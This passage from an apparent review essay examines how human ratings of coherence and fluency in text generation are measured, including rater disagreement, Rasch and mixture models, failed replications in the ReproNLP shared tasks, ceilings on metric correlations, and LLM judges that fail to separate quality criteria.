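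| Correlation of one rater's scores with the same rater's scores a month later | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An evaluator who computes one agreement coefficient sees only the top row and can't tell the pools apart. Hiring more people is the right response to the careless pool, but in the mixed pool it produces a more stable average of two things, which shares only half its variance with either. The last two rows distinguish the pools, but researchers rarely publish correlations for each pair of raters and almost never ask people to rate the same texts again. Educational testing has the same limitation. NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* warns that agreement statistics can't establish the amount or type of inaccuracy in raters' scores.

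Another safeguard, dropping raters who disagree with everyone else, can make the problem worse. Suppose a panel from the careful pool has seven topic readers and three link readers, and the evaluator correlates each person's scores with the mean of the other nine. The topic readers get about 0.65 and the link readers about 0.20, so any cutoff between those figures removes exactly the three link readers. The average correlation between raters then rises from 0.32 to 0.6, which looks like an improvement, but System A's mean falls from 3.1 to 2.5 because the raters who valued its strength are gone.

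Careless raters are outliers too, and they should be removed. Researchers can identify them without relying on agreement between raters. Karpinska and colleagues used reading time, and Xie and colleagues used control texts. A control text works best if it is bad under every plausible interpretation of the criterion, as a string of random words is.

### Whether disagreement is a fault or a finding

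Computational linguists long took low agreement as a sign of bad data. Many use Klaus Krippendorff's scale, under which data with agreement below 0.67 should be discarded and data between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. Researchers can raise agreement in several ways. *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2018) describes a 1999 study that merged similar dictionary senses of nouns, cutting the average from 7.6 senses per noun to 4 and raising kappa from 0.463 to 0.862. In a 2016 study, three raters discussed their criteria over three rounds and reached agreement of 0.94 on one criterion.

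Amidei and colleagues reject the assumption that higher agreement is always better. They tried to write guidelines for rating computer-generated questions about a paragraph, with criteria that included fluency, and revised the guidelines after each of several pilot rounds. In the last round, seven people rated ten questions, and agreement was still below 0.67 on every criterion, with a low of 0.11. The raters then went through their differences one by one. Across all the rounds, which covered 100 questions, raters disagreed 55 times about the language and 78 times about how well a question fitted its paragraph.

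Some of the differences were matters of taste. Some British raters found a question ending "were first published in what city?" awkward and wanted "which". Others came from differences in knowledge. The researchers had deliberately scrambled one question into "How many Time incarnations can a Lord have?", which made sense only to raters who had watched *Doctor Who*. Amidei and colleagues conclude that low agreement is part of the nature of language. They propose an expected range of agreement for each task, with an upper limit as well as a lower one, because agreement above the range may mean that the instructions are too restrictive. How to find these limits is still an open question.

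Amidei and colleagues' examples don't all support this conclusion. In one, a question mentioned the "Palace of Four Windows" when the paragraph described the Palace of the Four Winds. Only some raters noticed, and the others were wrong. In another, two experts disagreed even though they had a 449-page manual for annotating grammar. But the researchers who ran that experiment attributed the limit on agreement mainly to the difficulty of following a well-defined scheme, which leads to errors rather than legitimate variety.

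Their stronger argument is that if evaluators keep tightening instructions until raters agree, the raters may be agreeing on something narrower than the quality of the language, and developers will then optimize systems for that. Guidelines that told raters to count words like "therefore" would probably produce excellent agreement, but the score would measure cohesion rather than coherence.

In a second paper, *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) looked at 135 papers with human evaluations from the previous decade of language generation conferences. Only 24 reported agreement between raters, and most of those evaluations would have to be discarded under Krippendorff's scale. Amidei and colleagues recommend reporting correlation as well. When three experts scored 5,822 image captions from 1 to 4, kappa was 0.52 but the correlation was 0.98. The experts differed in strictness,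 with one regularly scoring higher than the second and the second higher than the third, but they put the captions in nearly the same order.

Low agreement with high correlation therefore suggests that the raters differ in strictness. When both are low, the raters may have read the question differently or been careless. The choice of correlation measure also matters. Amidei and colleagues used Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which compares texts in pairs and ignores any pair that either rater scored as equal. Suppose one rater calls nine of ten questions fluent, and another calls only three of those nine fluent. They agree on four of the ten questions, which is worse than chance (kappa is −0.25), but gamma is 1, based on only three pairs of questions. In the pilot study, three native speakers also reached a gamma of 1 for fluency on ten questions with a yes-or-no scale. Amidei and colleagues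 take this as a sign that the native speakers had different but strong interpretations of fluency, but a gamma based on so little data is weak evidence.

The paper also shows how easily a minority view among judges can look like an error. Six judges in a question-generation competition rated several criteria, including how varied the questions were. On variety, the scores of judges 1, 2, 3 and 5 mostly correlated well with one another, while the scores of judges 4 and 6 correlated less well with those of judges 1 and 5. Amidei and colleagues suggest that judges 4 and 6 lacked a sound interpretation of the criterion and advise caution with their scores. But the two might have shared a different interpretation, which cannot be checked because they never rated the same questions.

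In the talk "Disagreement in Human Evaluation: Blame the Task not the Annotators", whose abstract appears in *Human Evaluation of NLP Systems (HumEval)* (2021), Lucia Specia separates causes of disagreement that come from the raters from those that come from the task. Raters may lack training, motivation, expertise or honesty. The task may have a poor definition, guidelines or set-up, or may be inherently subjective. Specia considers inherent subjectivity much harder to deal with than the other causes.

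In 2022, Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible and meaningful differences between raters. Many researchers have since adopted it, though not all of them treat every difference this way. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not classify variation as signal or noise in advance. According to *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), earlier work attributes variation to ambiguity, plausible differences in interpretation and characteristics of the individual raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a position paper, reserves the term for variation caused by ambiguity or subjectivity, and excludes carelessness and misunderstood instructions. It also cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or scored chatbot answers. Raters disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples, and pure error explained fewer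 than a quarter of these disagreements.

Which side is right depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the evaluator wants to measure how well sentences connect, and explains this on the rating form, they can treat a rater who lowers the score for a change of topic as mistaken. They can reasonably train that rater, as long as the paper reports the score as a measure of how well sentences connect.

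Averaging over readings is legitimate when a publisher wants to know how customers will react to the texts, because customers won't have read any guidelines and any disagreement reflects real differences among them. But the panel has to contain the readings in the same proportions as they occur among customers. If 50 per cent of the panel were link readers, the publisher would choose system A, although a readership with 40 per cent link readers would prefer B on average.

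Many papers draw conclusions about coherence in general from rating forms that don't define the word. When raters disagree in these studies, it is mostly because they interpret the question differently. Training them before deciding what coherence should mean would replace this accidental mix of interpretations with the trainer's unexamined preference.

### A test for shared and separate truths

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, try to settle the matter with data. They replace the single true label of text j with a truth for each rater i:

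μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

μ_j is the interpretation of text j that raters share, and δ_ij is a stable difference in how rater i sees that text. The model has separate terms for text difficulty, for a rater's general tendencies, such as strictness, and for passing lapses. A rater who reads for topic and marks down a wandering passage has a large δ_ij, while one who marks it down because of tiredness has a lapse.

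The test needs an unusual dataset. Four raters had decided, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, and had explained each decision in writing. Two months later, the same people judged all the decisions and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. Chew and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in these verdicts came from each source:

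| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| The judge | 1.16 |
| The pair of sentences | 0.94 |
| The particular combination of original rater and judge | 0.23 |
| The original rater | 0.02 |

If everyone is estimating one truth and some items are simply hard, most of the variation should come from the pair of sentences. If people hold stable readings of their own, some judges should regularly accept certain raters' reasoning and reject others', which would appear as variation tied to the combination of rater and judge. Chew and colleagues' conclusion that the data fit separate readings better seems too strong, because this combination accounts for only about a tenth of the total variation, much less than the sentences do. The judge accounts for the largest share, but a judge who rejects many explanations from everyone may just be strict. With only four raters, all these estimates are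 rough except the one for the sentences.

Chew and colleagues caution that two people may agree because they share a reading, but also because they use the same shortcut, learned from the same training examples or have the same expertise. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) adds some support for lasting differences between people in the same data, since the four raters differed in how often they agreed with particular colleagues and how often they chose each label. Chew and colleagues' advice is sensible whatever this dataset shows. Researchers should clarify the items and instructions if hard items cause most of the disagreement, and collect more information about the raters and keep their answers separate if individual readings do.

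### Looking for the readings behind a mean

Ordinary coherence ratings come without written explanations or second rounds, but they still contain more than the mean. The easiest thing to publish is how many raters chose each number. Suppose link readers split evenly between 4 and 5 for system A, topic readers split evenly between 2 and 3, and everyone gives system B a 3 or a 4:

| Score | System A | System B |
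|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 25% | 60% |
| 2 | 25% | 0% |
| Mean | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The table shows that the two systems' scores are distributed very differently, even though their means don't reflect this. But it doesn't show that raters interpreted the criterion in two ways. The two groups' scores lie so close together that A's distribution is flat rather than having two peaks. A flat distribution could equally come from a system that writes some very good and some very bad texts, so researchers should look at the spread of scores for each text, which differences between texts can't affect.

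Results for each rater are more informative than the average. In the example, half the raters would have A ahead by about 1.1 and the other half would have B ahead by about 0.9, so a list of each rater's gap would show two groups. To separate the groups reliably, each rater has to score enough texts. If a rater's scores for each system have a standard deviation of about one point and the rater scores 19 texts from each system, the gap has a standard error of about 0.32, small enough to tell 1.1 from −0.9. With two texts from each system, the standard error would be about one point. The average coherence rater in the RETRO study scored roughly 19 texts per system.

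Reporting each rater's results separately can also reveal problems when there are few raters. Garcés Arias (2026), in *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation*, reanalysed the quality ratings from *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, in which two raters had scored 250 machine-written texts. One automatic score compares a text's predictability and lack of repetition with those of a human continuation of the same prompt. It correlated at 0.527 with the average of the two raters, but at 0.554 with one rater and 0.300 with the other.

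One rater may have been less careful. In the classical model, random error lowers a rater's correlations with all outside measures by the same factor. Another automatic score, which measures whether repetition develops over the course of a text as it does in human writing, correlated at 0.507 and 0.436 with the same two raters. The lower correlation is 54 per cent of the higher for the first score and 86 per cent for the second. Carelessness alone should have produced similar percentages, so the two raters probably valued somewhat different things. Both percentages are uncertain because there were only 250 texts. The ratings also concern overall quality, so they can't show what either rater meant by coherence. Garcés Arias recommends caution in treating agreement with the average rating as a stable preference.

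With more raters, researchers can group people whose scores rise and fall together. In the careful pool described earlier, link readers correlate at 0.6 with one another and at about 0 with topic readers, so sorting the correlation table reveals two groups. This method requires raters to have scored the same texts, which crowdsourcing often prevents by giving each worker a different batch. The competition judges who never scored the same texts are a small example of this problem.

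A mixture model does the grouping and the scoring together. It assumes that there are a few types of rater, and estimates how common each type is, how each type scores each system, and how likely each person is to belong to each type. For one rater, the probability of the whole set of scores is

p₁·P(scores | type 1) + p₂·P(scores | type 2) + …

Suppose link readers give 90 per cent of A's texts a 4 or a 5, topic readers give 20 per cent of them those scores, and the two types of reader are equally common. A rater gives high scores to three of four texts by A. The probability of this pattern is proportional to 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 for a link reader and to 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 for a topic reader, so there is a 92 per cent probability that the rater is a link reader. A generous topic reader could produce the same scores but would rate B highly too, so the model must also include the rater's scores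 for other systems.

*Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes a model of this kind, built by researchers who study racist language. It sorts raters into clusters with similar perspectives and gives every text a separate position on each cluster's own severity scale. Applied to the example, it would ideally return 4.5 and 3.4 for one cluster, 2.5 and 3.4 for the other, and the size of each cluster.

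A model that sorts raters into clusters doesn't show what distinguishes them. Someone has to read the texts the clusters rate differently and guess the reason, or have both clusters rate texts altered in a single respect. The estimated share of raters in each cluster describes the people who took part, not the people who will read the texts.

### Many-facet Rasch models

Many examinations have to compare candidates whose essays went to different examiners, some stricter than others. Many-facet Rasch models, which John Linacre developed in the 1980s from the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, put the quality of the essay, the difficulty of the question and the strictness of the examiner on one scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain the model with hate-speech ratings. For text n, question i and rater j, the odds of choosing score k over the next lower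 score are given by

log(P_k / P_k−1) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The four terms are how much of the quality the text has (θ), how hard it is to get a high score on the question (δ), how severe the rater is (α) and how high the step up to score k is (τ). A rater who is one unit more severe has about 2.7 times lower odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3, whatever the text. The steps can differ in size, as in the ordered-probit model.

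The correction matters when raters see different texts. If a strict rater scored most of system A's output, A's raw mean would be too low. The model would compare that rater's other scores with those of colleagues and raise its estimate of A's quality. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses a model of this family to separate summary quality from rater severity in OpenAI's summarisation data.

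The model also provides checks that an agreement coefficient doesn't. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer ten questions about each of up to 5,990 social media comments. On the question about violence, the models agreed well, with an alpha of 0.758. However, the estimated step up to a stronger answer was sometimes lower than the step before it, so at least one of the five answers barely functioned as a distinct level. The collection's creators had also needed to merge answers in the human ratings on most of the questions.

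Another check adds a term for each combination of rater and question, and this term was statistically significant in 30 of 90 cases. All nine models were more likely to apply the overall label "hate speech" than their general severity predicted, and were generally less likely to say that a comment called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol infer from the models' largest disagreements with people that the models took the severe questions more literally and applied the overall label more broadly. This difference in reading was visible only because there were ten questions to compare. If a form has only one question about coherence, this check can't separate a rater's unusual reading of it from that rater's general severity.

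When data don't fit the model, Sachdeva and Boudol follow Rasch's tradition in keeping the model and treating the poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the construct. Most statisticians would adjust the model instead. For coherence ratings, following Rasch's tradition would mean asking what the misfitting raters had in mind before removing them.

The standard model can't represent two readings of a criterion, because it gives each text a single quality θ and each rater a single severity α. Severity moves a rater's scores for A and B in the same direction, so no values of α can make one rater put A a point ahead while another puts B a point ahead. The model therefore estimates each system's quality as somewhere between the two readings, much as the mean does, and the conflict ends up in the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. If the two groups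 of raters are about equally large, the overall fit may still look normal, because the model can treat the conflict as random error and place the texts closer together on its scale.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model to the ratings that three experts and five crowd workers had given to 1,600 SummEval summaries, with the four criteria in place of the questions. It counted each pairing of a summary and a criterion as a case, and called a case hard if the average distance between the ratings and the model's predictions was above the median. For coherence, 57.3 per cent of cases were hard, compared with 50.8 per cent for consistency, 48.9 per cent for fluency and 43.0 per cent for relevance. The overall fit was good, as the standardised residuals had a standard deviation of 1.015 against an expected value of 1.

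Human ratings of coherence have the most residual variation, which rater strictness, difficulty and the overall quality of the summary can't explain. Cong and colleagues suggest that people may apply more nuanced or variable standards to coherence, and different interpretations of coherence would be one example. They warn that a large residual may also reflect a flaw in the statistical model. The model uses a single measure of quality for each summary across all four criteria, so a summary that is fluent and relevant but incoherent will have large residuals even if all eight raters agree. Disagreement seems to matter more, though. Across the coherence cases, residual size had a rank correlation of −0.854 with a local measure of agreement that accounts for the distance between scores. Raters could still have disagreed because they read the question differently, because they were careless or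 because crowd workers and experts have different tastes.

More elaborate rating models relax some of the assumptions of simpler ones. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists several that often fail, including that all raters are equally consistent, that a rater is equally severe towards everyone, and that severity doesn't change during a session. A model that relaxes these assumptions can account for a rater who tires after fifty stories. But it needs more ratings from each person, and it still assumes that the scores reflect a single quality unless the modeller includes several.

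No version of the Rasch model can detect a misreading that all raters share. A Rasch model of the RETRO study's coherence ratings could adjust for strict workers, estimate sensible steps between the scale's five points and fit the data very well, but its "coherence" score for each text would still measure relevance.

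## What the ambiguity does to replications, automatic metrics and LLM judges

Researchers often repeat a published evaluation to see whether the result holds, or use its scores to check an automatic metric or an LLM judge. In both cases they need to know what the raters judged, and they can't always learn that from the paper.

### Running an evaluation again

In the ReproHum project, labs in many countries repeat published human evaluations of language technology to learn what makes some more reproducible than others. The organisers first had to find evaluations that could be repeated. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, report that only 13 per cent of the papers they considered were suitable. The obstacles named in the title forced the team to rethink the project's whole design.

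The evaluations that labs repeated were the well-documented ones, whose authors answered questions and supplied detailed information. Even so, some details of the original experiments were unclear. In the first batch, the organisers tried to settle all of them, but they later gave this up as infeasible and had the labs agree on a sensible solution instead. For one study, in which people ranked explanations for fact-checking verdicts, two teams recalculated the published averages from the original raw responses. Neither team reproduced the published figures, and their results also differed.

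Evaluations in newer papers are not much easier to repeat. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 for twenty details that a reader would need, such as the number of raters, their instructions and their pay. The median paper reported seven. Nearly all named the qualities they had evaluated, but only about half included the guidelines for raters. The coders gave credit for any information, however thin, so reporting is probably worse than these figures suggest. Agreement between the coders was moderate, with a kappa of 0.51 on yes-or-no questions, though the paper's sample paragraph of good reporting gives 0.54 for the same measure.

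The labs reported their results in a yearly series of shared tasks called ReproNLP. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, collect the figures from 2023 to 2025 and expect that edition to be the last. They measure how far the average scores moved with a coefficient of variation, which is the spread of the repeated scores as a percentage of their mean, corrected for small samples. Values up to about 10 count as good, up to about 30 as medium, and anything higher as poor. Four of the experiments that labs ran three times, counting the original, concern fluency or coherence:

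| Criterion | Original study | What raters did | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Lin et al. | Scored each text 0, 1 or 2 | 9.9 |
| Fluency | Liu et al. | Chose the more fluent of two texts, or a tie | 22.0 |
| Fluency | August et al. | Scored each text from 1 to 4 | 26.9 |
| Coherence | Puduppully and Lapata | Chose the better of two texts | 21.1 |

These figures are in the middle of the range. Choosing which of two paraphrases better preserves the meaning of a sentence gave variations of about 4 and 6. The worst figures came from counting things, which one might expect to be easy. In one experiment the original raters counted 79 repetitions in a system's output and the new ones counted 156. (The measure also exaggerates differences between small numbers, so a change from 0 repetitions to 13 scores 199.)

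Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, print the scores for each system. August, Reinecke and Smith had asked two people to rate the fluency of computer-written definitions of scientific terms. Labs in Tilburg and Groningen repeated this, again with two raters each:

| System | Original | Tilburg | Groningen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.02 |
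| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.57 | 2.40 |
| DExperts | 2.33 | 2.28 | 1.81 |

All three systems scored lower in both reruns, GeDi by up to 0.8 points on a four-point scale, but their ranking did not change.

The order was less stable in the study by Liu et al., who compared DExperts with four rivals. Belz and Thomson take the most common answer as the result of each comparison, and by that standard each rerun confirmed only two of the four results. Much of the change comes from ties, which made up 33 to 40 per cent of answers in the original, depending on the rival, but 19 to 23 per cent in one rerun and 28 to 32 per cent in the other. Without the ties, the three runs look more alike. In every run, DExperts was within two percentage points of GPT-2 and ahead of PPLM and GeDi, though once it led GeDi by only one point. The only real disagreement was over DAPT, which beat DExperts by 9 and 11 points in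 two runs and lost by 2 in the third. The question apparently left raters to decide how big a difference had to be before they called one text more fluent, and the panels decided differently.

Across the four reruns of these two fluency studies, 10 of 14 pairwise orders stayed the same. For coherence, the 2025 overview reports the variation but not the orders.

A rerun can confirm a study's results without showing what its ratings measure. Yao et al. had people rate questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5 for readability, which the form explained as "grammarly correct and clear language". Belz and Thomson point out that this refers to three criteria: readability, grammaticality and clarity. Two reruns confirmed the order of the systems, though the average ratings moved by at most 0.24 in one and fell by 0.57 to 0.94 in the other. But a rerun uses the same form, so if raters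 everywhere take "readable" to mean "grammatical", the result will repeat and still be about grammar. Likewise, repeating the RETRO study's coherence ratings would again measure relevance.

A failed rerun is just as hard to interpret when the rating form is vague. The new raters may have been careless, or the panel may have had a different mix of interpretations of the criterion, which can reverse the order of two systems without anyone making a mistake. Belz and Thomson report that scores for simple judgements such as clarity and fluency tend to be more reproducible, but add that inconsistent criterion names make such conclusions shaky. Their records classify the fluency criterion in Lin et al. as a matter of form alone, and the other two fluency criteria as form and content together. In *HEDS 3.0*, a datasheet for documenting human evaluations, Belz and Thomson (2025) therefore ask for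 both the name raters saw and the standard criterion it corresponds to.

### The case for comparisons within one study

The reruns support the usual defence of these ratings, which is that when a paper compares two systems with the same raters, question and scale, its scores don't have to mean the same thing as another paper's. Belz and Thomson write that in many contexts people care most about the order of two systems, and that the scores in a rerun can look poor even when every finding holds. This happened with the fluency of scientific definitions, where the rerun confirmed all six pairwise orders.

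The defence has limits. The order held there because the gaps were large, with neighbouring systems in the original 0.5 to 0.9 of a point apart. Where Liu et al. found systems close together, the top-ranked system changed between reruns. Large gaps are also where raters who interpret the criteria differently are most likely to agree, since a system that writes gibberish scores badly under any interpretation.

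The system that wins a comparison is better only at whatever the raters judged, and comparing systems within one study does not correct a misleading name for that quality.

The defence also does not cover any use of the score itself. A developer who required an average fluency of at least 3 would have accepted GeDi on the original ratings and rejected it on both reruns. Someone who compared GeDi's 3.20 in the original paper with SVM's 3.02 from Groningen would conclude that GeDi was more fluent, contrary to the ratings of all three panels. Readers make the same kind of comparison whenever they set a new system's score beside one from an older paper.

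### Automatic metrics and the ceiling on correlation

Automatic metrics are formulas or programs that score texts without human raters. BLEU, the best known, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. Researchers usually justify a metric by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings, so any weakness in the ratings carries over to the metric. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) argue that repeating a human evaluation should lead to the same conclusions, especially when the evaluation is used to validate metrics, and that researchers hardly ever check whether it does.

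Unreliable ratings limit how high the correlation can go. In the classical model of a rating, X = T + E, let T stand for everything that raters respond to consistently, whether or not it is coherence. Let the metric's score likewise be M = S + D, where S is what the metric consistently measures and D is its own random error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to everything else, they add nothing to the covariance of X and M, but they do add to the two variances. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives

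corr(X, M) = corr(T, S) × √(reliability of X × reliability of M)

Since corr(T, S) can't be more than 1, the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A formula like BLEU gives the same text the same score every time, so its reliability is 1. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a metric that captured exactly what the raters respond to would correlate with their ratings at only √0.5 ≈ 0.71. A metric with a correlation of 0.6 has then reached about 85% of the maximum.

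The ceiling can be much lower than that. Mei and colleagues found that three was the most common number of raters. If each of the three is as unreliable as the crowd workers on the first day of Karpinska and colleagues' study, whose alpha for coherence was 0.14, their average has a reliability of 0.42 / 1.28 ≈ 0.33, and the ceiling is about 0.57. The ceiling is higher when researchers correlate averages for whole systems, because averaging over many texts removes most of the random error. A metric can therefore rank systems well and single texts badly, and a correlation is hard to interpret unless the paper says whether it was computed over systems or single texts.

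A high correlation has a different problem, because T includes everything that influences the raters. Suppose a panel is so large that random error has vanished, and its coherence scores depend equally on coherence and on a liking for long texts, which are unrelated to each other. Three metrics compete:

| What the metric measures | Correlation with the ratings | Correlation with coherence |
|---|---|---|
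| Coherence, perfectly | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Number of words | 0.71 | 0 |
| Coherence and length in equal parts | 1.0 | 0.71 |

A researcher who chooses a metric by its correlation with the ratings will pick the third, and will have no reason to prefer the first to a word count. To tell the metrics apart, the researcher would need texts of equal length or other evidence about what the ratings reflect.

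The same thing happens when panel members interpret "coherence" differently. A metric that matched one interpretation perfectly would look mediocre, while one that combined the interpretations in the same proportions as the panel would look excellent.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* looked at 183 mentions of metrics in 50 papers and found that only 21 to 36 per cent specified which quality the metric was supposed to measure. (The range reflects two people's judgements, which agreed only moderately.) In work on dialogue, 133 papers reported both BLEU and human fluency ratings. BLEU measures overlap with a reference text, which is an odd proxy for fluency because a fluent reply can use entirely different words, but it is hard to criticise a paper on those grounds if it never claims that BLEU measures fluency.

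### Eighteen ways to damage a text

A researcher can put the definition of coherence in an LLM judge's prompt, but the model may not follow it. The analysis by Xiao and colleagues showed that G-Eval's scores did not separate the criteria. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests experimentally what such judges respond to.

They read about 300 papers, drew up definitions of eleven common criteria and arranged them in a tree. Grammaticality, for instance, is part of fluency, and fluency is part of readability. They devised 18 kinds of alteration, each aimed at one criterion. Three were meant to harm fluency (repetition, passive sentences and odd word order), two coherence (wrong connecting words and sentences in a different order) and three grammaticality. The rest targeted simplicity, informativeness, invented details and contradictions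 of the source. An alteration should lower the score for its own criterion and for any broader criterion that contains it, and leave the other scores unchanged.

In one of the original texts, Josh wants to buy a tablet, Brian recommends other brands over Apple, and Josh will call Brian after work to discuss it. The version meant to be less coherent puts Josh's call first and his wish to buy a tablet last. In the version meant to be less grammatical, Josh "wantts" a tablet. GPT-4 produced the altered versions of 1,000 texts, following examples the researchers had written by hand.

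Forty people proficient in English checked a sample to confirm which criteria each alteration should affect. When they had detailed definitions, their answers matched the researchers' expectations 94.4 per cent of the time. Shorter definitions produced fewer matches and less agreement among the checkers.

GPT-3.5 then scored the original and altered texts on every criterion, using the detailed definitions. The table shows how far its average scores fell for some of the alterations:

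| Alteration | Criterion it was aimed at | Fluency | Coherence | Grammaticality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in a different order | Coherence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Wrong connecting words | Coherence | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Odd word order | Fluency | 1.30 | 0.66 | 1.48 | 0.36 |
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | Non-contradiction | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 2.52 |

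The judge's coherence score barely moved when the sentences were in the wrong order. It fell nearly eight times as far for spelling mistakes and about nineteen times as far when the text contradicted its source. A paper using this judge would report that a system that wrote in a muddled order was more coherent than one that made spelling mistakes. Contradictions lowered every score by at least 2.5 points, including the one for grammar.

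The checkers only said whether the score on a criterion should fall, so the experiment doesn't show how far people's own scores would have fallen. Swapping the sentences of a three-sentence summary might barely lower them, but that wouldn't explain the reaction to spelling. The detailed definition of fluency told raters to penalise repetition, but both GPT-3.5 and the human checkers largely ignored repetition.

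GPT-4, which Hu and colleagues tested on a fifth of the texts, was better at detecting the intended damage but worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically for judging, did badly at both.

Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five versions of each criterion's definition, from the bare name to a description of every point on the scale, and got nearly the same pattern of scores from each. Scores for different criteria were even more alike when the definitions were short. People's scores changed much more from one version to another. When the prompt gave no criterion at all, the models still penalised grammatical errors and contradictions. They seem to have rated the general quality of the text whatever the prompt asked for.

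Hu and colleagues tried to correct this by telling the models to consider only the stated criterion, making them list specific faults before scoring, having them check their own evaluations, and adding the definitions of the other criteria for contrast. Each method helped a little, but none helped reliably.

All three models are several generations old, and current ones may follow definitions far better. Hu and colleagues published the altered texts, so a researcher planning to use a current model to judge coherence can run the same test first. The texts are in English and at most a few hundred words long, so a good result wouldn't guarantee that the model judges longer documents well.

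### A poor judge or a poorly defined target

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* covers 3,334 papers from four conferences and finds LLM judges in 46 per cent of those from 2025, compared with less than 1 per cent before 2023. Human evaluation appears in 43 per cent, down from 51 per cent. Mei and colleagues' separate counts of papers on longer texts also give 43 per cent for 2025. Papers that use a judge are 1.28 times as likely to report a human evaluation as papers that don't, so judges aren't simply replacing people. But only 16 per cent of the 2025 papers compare the judge with human ratings. Among papers that used both and reported no comparison, about three quarters used at least one criterion for both, so they could have compared them.

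The meta-analysis includes comparisons that people extracted by hand from 70 papers. In these, LLM judges correlated moderately well with human ratings of overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4, and correlations varied a lot from study to study. The meta-analysis concludes that LLM judges do not capture specific linguistic qualities well.

That may be true, but the correlations alone don't show it. With three raters like the crowd workers above, the ceiling for coherence is 0.57, and a judge with a correlation of 0.4 reaches 70 per cent of it. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling would be 0.89 and the same judge would reach only 45 per cent. A reader can't tell which case applies without knowing how reliable the human ratings were, and only 46 per cent of the papers that Mei and colleagues checked reported any agreement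 between raters. Mei and colleagues also saw no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that used human ratings to check a judge.

Researchers now ask about fluency much less often in dialogue and summarisation, though it remains a common criterion in translation. The meta-analysis suggests this is because modern models are fluent enough. If so, fluency scores cluster at the top of the scale, with little real variation for a judge to match. In the earlier example of texts that become more alike, the reliability of the ratings falls from 0.7 to 0.25, which lowers the highest possible correlation from 0.84 to 0.5 even though the judge is the same and the raters are equally careful.

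On SummEval, GPT-4's coherence scores matched the experts' fluency scores better than the experts' coherence scores. Random error in the ratings can't explain this, because the experts agreed less about fluency than about coherence, which should have weakened the match with fluency. In this case at least, GPT-4 was measuring something other than coherence.

LLM judges and the human raters they are compared with are sometimes asked different questions about fluency. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) compares how papers have used SummEval's fluency ratings to test LLM judges. The human raters had scored whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, from 1 to 5, seeing five summaries at once. One later paper gave its judge a scale from 1 to 3 and a new definition that included spelling, punctuation and word choice. Another used the original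 definition but also tried a scale from 1 to 100. A third asked its judge which of two summaries was "more fluent relative to the passage", with no definition. A low correlation in such a test could come from the judge, the raters or the change of question.

Chehbouni and colleagues' main objection is more basic. Early papers on LLM judges relied on convergent validity, in this case agreement with human ratings. This only works if the ratings are themselves valid, which Chehbouni and colleagues doubt because researchers define criteria and instruct raters inconsistently. They argue that agreement with the ratings doesn't show which aspect of them the judge has matched, not that the ratings are worthless.

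They also cite a finding that correlations can look better than they should when the human raters are very uncertain. This is compatible with the ceiling, because many researchers test whether a judge agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. If one rater's reliability is 0.14, two raters' scores correlate at 0.14. A perfectly consistent judge whose scores correlate at 0.5 with what the raters consistently respond to will correlate with a single rater at 0.5 × √0.14 ≈ 0.19. The judge seems to outperform people, although it shares only a quarter of its variance with what the raters consistently respond to. Vaguer questions make this test easier to pass because they lower agreement between raters.

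In 2025, Belz and colleagues began using LLMs to settle cases where a replication contradicted the original result. They gave several models the raters' instructions and checked which panel the models agreed with. For an experiment on whether scientific definitions contained errors, the models agreed with the original study on all three pairs of systems. Belz and colleagues take this as a sign that the original was closer to the truth, while stressing that the other panel may have done nothing wrong. This inference is reasonable for factual errors, which exist whether or not a rater notices them. For fluency or coherence, models that apply their own standard of good text would probably agree with whichever panel happened to share it.

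## Alternatives to the single abstract rating

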